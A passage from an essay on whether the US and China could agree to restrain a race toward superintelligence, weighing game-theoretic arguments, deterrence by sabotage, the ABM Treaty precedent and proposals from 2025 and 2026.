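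#### Does belief in a decisive advantage imply fear?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the belief that usually motivates a race to superintelligence is a reason to avoid one. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. Rivals might then go to war to stop the project. The state that built the system could lose control of something able to defeat a superpower. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow democracy at home. Informed states should therefore prefer mutual restraint, which makes the race a trust dilemma.

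In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do so. Katzke and Futerman infer that an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect. This inference depends on the payoffs they chose, since the same calculation gives 50% in the assurance game described earlier.

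The main reply is that a government can believe AGI would bring an advantage without believing in the dangers. Trump expressed similar beliefs in September 2026, when he predicted that AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution and called fear of it a hoax. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the difficulty with an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider a Chinese lead as bad as extinction, they will build superintelligence.

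#### Would a lead really be decisive?

Fearon's 1995 article has an analogy for states that believe it would. Two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. Repeated dealings often help people cooperate, but they don't help here because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly doesn't survive to deal again.

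For war, Fearon expresses the idea as an inequality. No peace can enforce itself if

(chance of winning by striking first) − (chance of winning by striking second) > combined costs of war

with the costs measured as shares of what is at stake. If a state would win 90% of the time by attacking and 20% by waiting, the difference is 0.7. Peace fails if war costs each side 0.3 and holds if it costs each side 0.4. Fearon thought such extreme cases rare, and pointed out that even European leaders in July 1914 did not reason in this way. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies his theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of preemptive war.

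Fearon himself is much less worried about AGI. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to end great powers' vulnerability to nuclear attack. To disarm a nuclear rival, a state would need thousands of things to go right in an operation it could never rehearse. Even if the state had a perfect missile shield, the rival could smuggle bombs into the state's cities. He concludes that reaching AGI first would not bring a sudden military gain large enough to justify panic. He expects AGI to do more harm by helping terrorists and propagandists, and thinks the United States and China could have a common interest in preventing this.

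If Fearon is right, B is smaller than many Americans assume, but that makes a restraint agreement easier only if his argument persuades people in both Washington and Beijing.

### Restraint without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that states rely on threats. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The methods range from covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run to physical strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation already exists, and want states to stabilize it by communicating how they would escalate, building data centers far from cities and being more open about what happens inside those centers.

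Their proposal needs less agreement about danger than a treaty would. A government might sabotage a project because it expects its rival to lose control of AI, or because it expects its rival to keep control and dominate everyone else. Belief in a decisive lead makes a treaty harder in the worked example, but it makes the threat of sabotage more credible. The proposal still requires both governments to take AGI seriously, because a skeptical government would have no reason to risk war over a project it expected to fail, and its rival could race without fear of sabotage.

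Critics doubt that the scheme would be stable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites two of them, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Michael Mazarr. Abecassis argues that the scheme needs changes before it would meet the conditions for deterrence. One problem is that a government that wrongly believed its rival was months from superintelligence might bomb a data center training an ordinary commercial model. Karl Mueller, writing in the same 2025 volume as Fearon, adds that victims may be unable to tell who carried out a covert attack, which makes it harder to deter saboteurs by threatening to retaliate. A shared belief that AGI is near and decisive could therefore discourage bids for dominance but make a war by mistake more likely.

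Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume as Mueller that uncertainty is the greater danger, and that faster and more visible progress toward AGI could be safer than a long period of suspicion. This conflicts with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that knowledge of a rival's progress can make a race more reckless. The conflict is partly about which danger matters most, since Kreps is concerned with war between states and the 2016 model covers accidents. A US–China dialogue that revealed how close the two countries were in their progress toward AGI might make war less likely but accidents more likely.

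### The ABM Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union once agreed to limit missile defenses after their views of them had moved closer. In June 1967 the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that such defenses were dangerous because if one side built them, the other would build more missiles to get through. Kosygin rejected the idea that defending one's own people was wrong. The Soviet Union was already building a system around Moscow.

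Five years later, in May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. By then, Soviet officials had accepted at least part of McNamara's reasoning. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site.

A change of belief is one possible explanation. Another is that Soviet leaders wanted to stop a competition they expected to lose, after the US Senate narrowly approved an American system in 1969. American supporters had promoted the system partly as a bargaining chip. It is similarly unclear whether Chinese statements about AI in 2026 reflect fear, weakness or both.

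The treaty lends some support to both arguments about convergence. Neither government could build a defense that would stop a full-scale attack, so both gave up something they did not expect to work well. But they took missile defense seriously enough to negotiate for two and a half years, and neither had to believe that the first country to perfect it would rule the world. In the worked example's terms, they feared what a race would cost and had fairly modest hopes of winning. That combination may be the most favorable one for an AI agreement too.

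The agreement lasted as long as both governments wanted it. The United States withdrew in 2002, after its leaders decided they needed defenses against smaller states such as North Korea. Russia still valued the treaty but could not keep the United States in it.

AI would be harder to limit than interceptors, which satellites could observe and analysts could count. In another chapter of the 2025 volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are often identical and are spread throughout the economy. Inspectors with enough access to verify compliance would also learn valuable secrets.

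Katzke and Futerman reply that this applies to AI in general but not to superintelligence. They expect that building superintelligence would take unusually large data centers, which would be hard to hide, and point out that no economy can depend on a system that does not exist yet. Their argument has become less convincing since 2024 because companies now approach AGI through the same models they sell to businesses, so a limit on the most advanced models would affect products people already use.

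### Proposals of 2025 and 2026

The broadest proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, published in October 2025. Its signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and strong public support for building it. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute objected that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage, and cited Eddie Wu's plans for Alibaba. This is a good argument against the United States stopping alone, but it applies much less to a ban that binds both countries. Wu's plans could equally be a reason to seek such a ban.

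*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and stop research that could lead to superintelligence. Both governments would have to believe that the danger is high and that AGI is close enough to justify monitoring chips and laboratories.

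Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, prefers common standards of safety and security to a ban. In the 2025 volume, he suggests countries could make access to advanced chips depend on compliance, backed by tariffs, embargoes and, in extreme cases, the threat of force. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems visibly different from civilian ones, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks, without limiting AI's abilities.

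Chinese scholars have asked for less. The talks that Xiao and colleagues recommend would put no cap on what models can do, and Sun Chenghao advises both countries to begin with less sensitive subjects. Qi Haotian, another contributor to their collection, warns that both could "win the race but lose security". But he thinks neither country is willing to look weak in military AI, and that both want to shift the balance of power in their favor as well as protect themselves. If he is right, reassurance alone would not be enough to secure restraint.

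| Proposal | What it would restrict | What both governments would need to believe |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | All development of superintelligence, until it is safe and has public support | Superintelligence is possible and too dangerous to build now |
| Draft international agreement | Large training runs and some research | The danger is high and near enough to justify close monitoring |
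| Hendrycks and colleagues' deterrence | Bids for AI dominance, through threats of sabotage | A rival's success or failure could threaten their survival |
| Brundage's standards | Unsafe or insecure development | Corner-cutting abroad could harm them at home |
| Vaynman and Volpe's cartel | Military AI that looks like civilian AI | Confusion between the two could cause a conflict |
| Xiao's and Sun's cooperation | No limit on capability | Existing and near-term AI poses shared risks |

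Two governments that disagreed about AGI could still adopt Xiao's and Sun's suggestions, which resemble the 2026 dialogue and incident channel. A limit on large training runs would require much more agreement, and wording is a further obstacle. Lu Chuanying writes in the Tsinghua collection that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, although official translators rendered *tongyong rengong zhineng* as AGI in March 2026. American documents now use "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. Negotiators would probably do better to define a limit by a measurable quantity, such as the computing power used to train a model, which both sides could accept without agreeing on what AGI is.
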